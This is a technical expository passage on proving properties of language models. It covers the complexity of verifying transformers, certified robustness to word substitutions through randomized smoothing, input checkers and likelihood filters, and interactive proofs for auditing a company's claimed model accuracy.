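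Fixed-width numbers, such as the 16-bit numbers common in deployed models, also make the question decidable without a length limit, but it is still hard. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers in which each attention head attends to a single position. For these, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require memory exponential in the size of the transformer. This is because small transformers can check very long counts. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number k, but whose shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2^k) tokens. For k = 10, that length is a number with 309 digits. Testing shorter strings would never reveal that the transformer accepts anything. A context window rules out such strings, so this difficulty doesn't carry over to deployed models.

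*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) shows that a similar problem arises for state space models, which read a string from left to right and keep a running summary instead of using attention.

Feng and Stiller locate part of the boundary between easy and hard cases. Suppose the last token of the input is fixed, the model chooses between two output tokens, and it has a single attention head with no further processing after it. The head computes a weighted mean of values v_i with positive weights b_i, and both depend only on the token at position i. The model picks the first output token if

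$$\beta + \frac{\sum_i b_i v_i}{\sum_i b_i} > 0, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sum_i b_i\,(v_i + \beta) > 0$$

where β is a constant. Each term in the second sum depends on one position, so the largest possible sum comes from choosing the best token at each position separately. With 20 free positions and GPT-2's vocabulary, about a million evaluations decide a statement about 10^94 strings. The method still works if earlier layers combine each token with a few neighbours, although the cost rises steeply with the number of neighbours.

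With two heads, removing the fractions produces products of sums, so the best token at one position depends on the tokens at all the others. Exact certification is then intractable in general, though the hard cases that Feng and Stiller construct can involve extremely small differences between scores. With two layers of one head each, certification remains hard when the differences are larger. Both cases have far fewer heads than GPT-2, which has twelve layers of twelve heads.

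The table lists how hard it is to decide whether a model accepts any string at all.

| Kind of model | Strings | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax encoder with rich position information | Any length | Undecidable | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Softmax, two attention layers, no position information | Any length | Undecidable | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |
| Attention to a single position | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
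| Hardmax encoder with rich position information | Up to n tokens | NP-complete | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| State space model | Up to n tokens | NP-complete | Alsmann and Lange |
| Two global attention layers, one head each | Limited length, from a template | NP-complete | Feng and Stiller |
| One global head after short local windows | Limited length | Polynomial time | Feng and Stiller |

These results also limit compact proofs. Feng and Stiller show that, unless NP equals co-NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no proof system has a short proof of every true non-leakage statement that a computer can check quickly. A proof is short if its length is polynomial in the size of the model and the length limits.

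These results are all about classes of models, and the hard members are transformers built to encode a puzzle. They don't show that any particular trained model is hard to verify. They also don't rule out incomplete methods, which prove some true statements and give up on others. Such methods have made progress on simpler feed-forward networks, for which there is an annual verification competition, but Bergsträßer and colleagues say that transformers remain largely out of reach. They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't count as high, because verifying those might take much less computation.

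## Proofs that hold under stated conditions on the input

Binary search, a fast way to find an entry in a list, works only if the list is in order. The theorem about it therefore has a precondition: if the list is sorted, the search returns the right position. A theorem about a language model can have a precondition too. Someone chooses a set C of strings and proves

$$\text{for every } t \in C:\quad R(t, M(t)) = 1$$

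A theorem of this kind states that the model follows a rule R on every string in a set C. C has to leave out every string on which the model breaks R, and it has to be simple enough for a proof to handle. To be useful, it also has to contain most of the inputs the model will receive. These demands conflict, because the strings that are easiest to prove things about are rarely the ones people type.

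### Sets that a program can check

If a program can decide whether a string belongs to C, the provider can run it on each input and refuse those outside C. Every input that reaches the model then satisfies the precondition, even if an attacker chose it. The combined system therefore satisfies an all-strings statement, that for every input it either obeys R or returns a fixed refusal. The drawback is that it refuses some real inputs, and the provider can measure what share by running the checker on past inputs.

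Filtering outputs is simpler than refusing inputs when a fast program can judge each response separately. Refusing inputs is useful when judging a response takes too long, or when the rule compares responses to different inputs.

The simplest checkable condition is a limit on the input's length, but it doesn't help much. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion strings of two tokens, which is few enough for brute force, but 127 trillion strings of three.

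A grammar or template does better because it can allow long strings while keeping their number small. For example, a service might answer questions of the form *When it is 14:05 in Lima on 1 January, what time is it in Tokyo?* With 400 cities and 1,440 minutes in a day, there are about 230 million such questions, so the developer can run the model on all of them. If the model gets 50,000 wrong, the developer can remove those from C, and the theorem is true for the rest. If users choose the cities and the time from menus, the service refuses only the questions the model got wrong, but if they type freely, it also refuses *whats the time in tokyo if its 2pm here* and nearly everything else people say to a chatbot.

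The full run removes all doubt about the questions it covers, while testing only a sample of them does not. But a task this easy to specify usually doesn't need a language model. A short ordinary program can convert times between cities, and the developer needs something like it anyway to know which answers are right.

### Word substitutions around a given text

We can start from a particular text and let C contain every text that differs from it by a few words. The rule R then requires the model to give the same answer for all of them. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that calls an airline's response to delayed flights *thoughtful*. Replacing that word with *polite* can change whether a model classifies the sentence as positive. Testing every variation is impossible. If each word of a 100-word review has four permitted substitutes, the review has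 5^100, or about 10^70, versions.

In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues proved that some answers of small text classifiers stay the same under every combination of permitted word substitutions. For each number inside the network, they computed a lower and an upper bound on the values that these combinations could produce. If the lower bound on the winning class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no combination changes the answer. The intervals between the bounds widen quickly from layer to layer because the method bounds each number separately. Suppose one substitute produces the pair (1, 0) and the other produces (0, 1). The sum is always 1, but each number lies between 0 and 1, so the computed interval for the sum is 0 to 2. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the intervals narrow, and the method works badly on models that were trained without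 this goal.

Later work on text classifiers has looked for tighter bounds. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) calls earlier methods computationally intensive and overly conservative, and proposes growth bounds, which limit how much a change in the input can change the output. *S-GBT* (2026) is a certificate built on these bounds.

Proofs about large language models need a method that doesn't analyze the network's internals. Wang and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which replaces a single run of the model with a vote. A program makes many copies of the text, hides a random selection of the words in each, runs the model on every copy, and returns the most common answer.

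Suppose an attacker changes d of the n words in the text, and each copy keeps s words visible. If none of the visible words is one of the changed ones, the copy looks the same as it would have without the attack, so the model gives it the same answer. The share of copies in which at least one changed word is visible is

$$\Delta \;=\; 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

The attack can therefore change the vote for any answer by at most Δ. If there are two possible answers and the winner has more than half of the votes after we subtract Δ, the attack can't change the result.

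For a text of 100 words with 10 visible in each copy, Δ is 10% for one changed word, 48% for six and 53% for seven. So the certificate can cover at most six changed words, even when the vote is unanimous. Six changes cover about 2 × 10^37 texts if each changed word can become any of 50,000 others. With 60 visible words, Δ is 60% for a single change, so the certificate can't cover even one changed word. Strong guarantees therefore require a model that can answer correctly from a small fraction of the text.

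There are too many possible selections of visible words to run the model on all of them, so Wang and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval to estimate the vote from a sample of copies. The guarantee then holds with a chosen confidence. At 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote among 1,000 copies certifies six changed words in the example, and 900 votes out of 1,000 certify four.

Wang and colleagues add several steps to get larger certificates, which make the guarantee harder to interpret. They replace the hidden words with synonyms instead of blanks. A synonym reveals something about the word it replaces, so two copies may differ even if every changed word is hidden. They multiply Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 for how stable the result is under this replacement, and the certificate is only as reliable as the value of that factor. They also have a language model first shorten the text to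 its most important words, and they count changes in the shortened text. Changing one word in the original could alter which words the model selects, and so change several words of the shortened version.

Testing could instead use the same 1,000 runs to try 1,000 random substitutions on the original model. If the answer never changed, the rule of three would limit the share of harmful substitutions to 0.3%, but an attacker only needs to find one. Smoothing covers every substitution within its limit, but its guarantee applies to the vote, not the original model, and each answer takes 1,000 runs.

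The guarantee is also only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. Wang and colleagues apply their method to mathematical word problems, and their theorem allows any word to replace any other. If a certificate covers replacing *five apples* with *nine apples*, and that replacement changes the correct answer, the system must be wrong on at least one of the two problems.

### Strings that a reference model finds likely

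A checker can also use a second language model to recognise plausible text, rejecting any input to which this reference model gives a probability below a threshold. These probabilities only determine which strings belong to C. Unlike in the bounds that carry a guarantee from a substitute distribution to text, they don't have to be close to the probabilities of natural text.

The threshold limits the size of C. At most 2^400 of the roughly 2^1562 strings of 100 tokens can have a probability of at least 2^-400, because the probabilities of more than 2^400 such strings would add up to more than 1. If the reference model needs about 3 bits per token for ordinary text, a typical text of 100 tokens has a probability of about 2^-300 and passes.

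The share of real text that the checker rejects is easy to measure, with one run of the reference model per text. It will mostly reject texts that are hard to predict, such as lists of serial numbers or passages in a language that was rare in the reference model's training data. It will also accept some strings that nobody would write, such as one sentence repeated many times, because repetition makes text very predictable. The checker stops attacks that rely on strings of unrelated tokens, but an attacker can get past it by writing in fluent English.

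A set of 2^400 strings is far too large for brute force, but for short inputs the threshold makes an exhaustive check possible. There are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, and at most 2^40 of them, or 1.1 trillion, have a probability of at least 2^-40. A program can list these by extending strings one token at a time, as Wadhwa and colleagues do for responses. A string is never more likely than its prefix, so the program can drop any prefix whose probability falls below 2^-40. At most 2^40 prefixes of each length survive, so the search takes at most about 11 trillion runs of the reference model on one token, which is comparable to one pass over a very large training corpus. Checking the model under study on the remaining strings takes a similar number of runs if the program reuses computation on shared prefixes.

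The result would be a theorem about every plausible input of ten tokens, including those an attacker would choose. Testing a sample of these inputs can't provide that guarantee. But at the same 4 bits per token, each further token multiplies the limit on the number of plausible inputs by 16, so for 20 tokens the limit is 2^80, or about 10^24.

For longer strings, a proof would have to cover C without listing its members, and the condition is hard to use in such a proof. "The input has at most 20 tokens" and "the brackets balance" are simple facts about a string, but "the reference model gives this string a probability of at least 2^-400" depends on the output of another large network, so the proof would have to analyse both networks at once.

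### Conditions measured on real text

Sometimes refusing inputs isn't acceptable, for example because the model is already in use. The theorem still gives a bound on the failure rate. Let S be the set of strings outside C. The model can only fail on strings in S, so for every input distribution D,

$$\Pr_{t\sim D}\big[R(t, M(t)) = 0\big] \;\le\; D(S)$$

The earlier example of trigger tokens was a case of this, where S is the set of strings that contain a trigger. Anyone who can recognise members of S can estimate D(S) by counting how many samples from D are in S, without a formula for D.

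For example, suppose a model is asked for the largest digit in a string of four digits, but it outputs the larger of the last two. We can prove from its weights that it is right whenever the largest digit occurs in one of the last two positions. S then contains the remaining strings, in which one of the first two digits is larger than both of the last two. If all 10,000 strings are equally likely, D(S) is 43.35%, and the proof guarantees an accuracy of 56.65%.

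Now suppose the real inputs are successive readings from a gauge that usually rises, and nobody has a formula for their distribution. In a random sample of 1,000 inputs, 12 belong to S. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives 95% confidence that D(S) is below 1.9%, and so that the accuracy is above 98.1%.

A cruder proof might show only that the model is right when the last digit is the largest. S is then bigger and might contain 90 of the 1,000 inputs. The table compares both proofs with an ordinary test on the same sample.

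| Method | What is counted | Count in 1,000 | Accuracy, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper proof | Inputs whose largest digit is only in the first half | 12 | At least 98.1% |
| Cruder proof | Inputs whose last digit isn't the largest | 90 | At least 89.4% |
| Ordinary test | Wrong answers | 12 | At least 98.1% |

On the same sample, the proof can never give a tighter upper bound on the failure rate than the test. Every input on which the model fails belongs to S, so the sample contains at least as many members of S as failures.

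The proof also lets a team use far more data, because counting members of S requires no correct answers and no runs of the model. A team that can grade 100,000 responses may be able to scan a billion independently drawn inputs for members of S. If it finds none, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate that is 10,000 times lower than the limit from testing 100,000 responses and finding no failures. The team also knows which inputs might fail and can send those to a person, which a test result alone doesn't make possible.

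For a language model, the obstacle is finding a suitable S. It must take little compute to recognise and be rare in real text, and the model must be proved right on every input outside it. Gross gives two capitalisations of the same word as an example of cases that a proof about a large model might merge. He told Filan that he expects most existing explanations of how models work to destroy the bound completely if they go beyond "these cases get the same treatment".

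Groups like these are too small to cover most new text. Suppose a developer has tested a million texts of 100 tokens and can prove that capitalising any subset of 20 particular words in each text leaves its result unchanged. Each group has 2^20 members, and together the groups contain about 10^12 strings. If text carries 3 bits per token, there are about 10^90 plausible texts of that length. Almost every new text therefore falls into S, so D(S) is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous. Larger groups, such as all English texts without digits, would cover much more, but the model will fail on some of their members.

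Gross expects a network that generalises to ignore many differences between inputs, and he suggests that language models should treat synonyms this way. In the toy task of finding the largest number, knowing that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token was enough to shorten the proof from exponential in the string length to cubic in the vocabulary size. Nobody has found a fact about a large language model that shortens a proof by a comparable amount.

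Samples can also be used to test a claim about how a model works. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, studied a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses of two terms and uses at most five variables in total. They derived a readable program from the attention patterns in the network's first block and from decision trees fitted to its second. The program splits the formula into clauses, then tries the possible assignments of true and false. They state four conditions for such a program. Two require its intermediate results to match the network's, and two require the network's output to stay the same when steps of the program replace parts of the network. Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε over the input distribution, which they check on unlabelled samples with Clopper–Pearson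 intervals.

Within each pair, one condition tests the steps separately and the other tests them in sequence. Palumbo and colleagues need both because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs, the separate tests only guarantee that the whole sequence is right on at least 50% of inputs, and with twenty such steps they provide no guarantee.

If someone also proves that the readable program is always correct, the model's failure rate is at most the rate at which the model and the program disagree. But estimating that rate means running both on each sampled input, so this amounts to an ordinary test, with the program supplying the correct answers. The other measurements add evidence about how the model reaches its answers.

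### Interactive proofs about an unknown distribution

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions. A good protocol lets an honest prover succeed with high probability and a dishonest one only rarely, however much computing power it has. Some of these protocols work for claims about a distribution that the verifier can sample from but cannot write down, such as the distribution of natural text.

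Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, applied the idea to trained models. Their prover offers a model h and claims that it is nearly the best in some class H of models:

$$L_D(h) \;\le\; \min_{h' \in H} L_D(h') + \varepsilon$$

Here L_D is the error rate under the unknown distribution D. The verifier can estimate the left-hand side without help by running h on about 1/ε² labelled samples. The right-hand side is harder to estimate. An error rate of 15% may be excellent or poor, depending on what the other models in the class achieve, and testing all of them may be impossible.

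A prover can help by pointing to evidence that no model in the class does better. Suppose the class contains spam filters that flag every message scoring at or above some threshold, and the prover claims that every filter has an error of at least 15%. It could support this by stating that 15% of all messages are spam scoring below 40, and another 15% are legitimate messages scoring 60 or more. Any threshold of 40 or higher misses all the spam in the first group, and any threshold of 60 or lower flags all the legitimate messages in the second. Every threshold falls in at least one of these ranges, so every filter has an error of at least 15%. The verifier only has to estimate the two percentages from its own samples.

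For a richer class built from many thresholds, Goldwasser and colleagues show that verifying takes far fewer samples than learning. They also construct a class for which the two take about the same number. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds further cases in which a prover helps. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) proves that, in general, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class is.

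A performance theorem about a fixed language model claims that the model's expected score is at least b, without comparing it with other models. This claim corresponds to the left-hand side of the inequality, and the verifier can check it by ordinary testing, so the protocols of Goldwasser and colleagues add nothing for this purpose.

In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) treat the case of a fixed model. The prover, typically the company that owns the model, claims an average score under an unknown distribution. In the simplest version of their protocol, the verifier draws a sample of inputs and sends it to the company. The company runs the model on all of them, grades the responses and returns the grades. The verifier checks that the average agrees with the claim, then picks a few items at random and grades the model's responses to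 them itself.

For example, suppose a company claims 95% accuracy, the verifier sends 1,000 prompts, and the company reports 950 correct responses. If only 850 are correct, at least 100 of the reported grades are false. If the verifier grades 30 randomly chosen responses instead of all 1,000, the probability that it misses every false grade is about 4%. To catch an exaggeration half as large, it needs about twice as many checks and four times as many prompts. Couteau and colleagues also give a version in which the company sends less data.

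The protocol saves work only in running the model and grading. Couteau and colleagues prove that the verifier still needs about as many fresh samples from the real distribution as an ordinary test would, no matter how long it interacts with the prover. The protocol is useful if expert graders are expensive, but it doesn't extend the claim to any text that testing would have missed. The certificate is also statistical, so the protocol measures performance with less of that work but doesn't prove a theorem about it.

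Human grading adds another limit, because the company's graders and the verifier's may honestly disagree. If they can disagree on 3% of responses, the company can defend an exaggerated claim as honest disagreement. Couteau and colleagues show that a protocol for right-or-wrong grades can then separate acceptable claims from unacceptable ones only if the two kinds of claim differ by more than 6 percentage points.

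The number of samples falls if a public program generates the inputs from random bits, because the verifier then generates only the few inputs that it checks. The random bits can come from a lottery drawn after the company has fixed the model, so the company can't prepare for them, and many auditors can reuse a single set of the company's results. But the certificate covers only the generated distribution, and Couteau and colleagues warn that claims about small groups transfer especially badly to real inputs. If the total variation distance to real inputs is at most 0.01 and a group makes up 5% of the generated inputs, their bound allows the group's failure rate to differ by up to 50 percentage points between generated and real inputs.

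A prover who could certify that the generated text is close to real text would solve the transfer problem, but proving closeness can take many samples. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with an all-knowing prover, a verifier needs on the order of √k samples to confirm that a distribution over k outcomes is uniform. The honest prover's answers depend only on the uniform distribution, so the verifier could compute them itself. If fewer samples were enough with a prover, they would also be enough without one, but testing uniformity without a prover is known to take on the order of √k samples. For a substitute distribution spread evenly over 2^300 strings, that is on the order of 2^150 samples.

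Canonne and colleagues find that proving a distribution is far from uniform takes only a constant number of samples. In one method, the verifier secretly flips a coin to decide whether to send the prover a sample from the distribution or a uniformly random one. The prover can usually tell which it received if the two distributions are far apart, but can only guess if they are the same. They extend the idea to two distributions that the verifier doesn't know, each known to a different prover. So a prover can show with few samples that a substitute differs from natural text, but applying a theorem about the substitute to natural text would require proof that the two are close.
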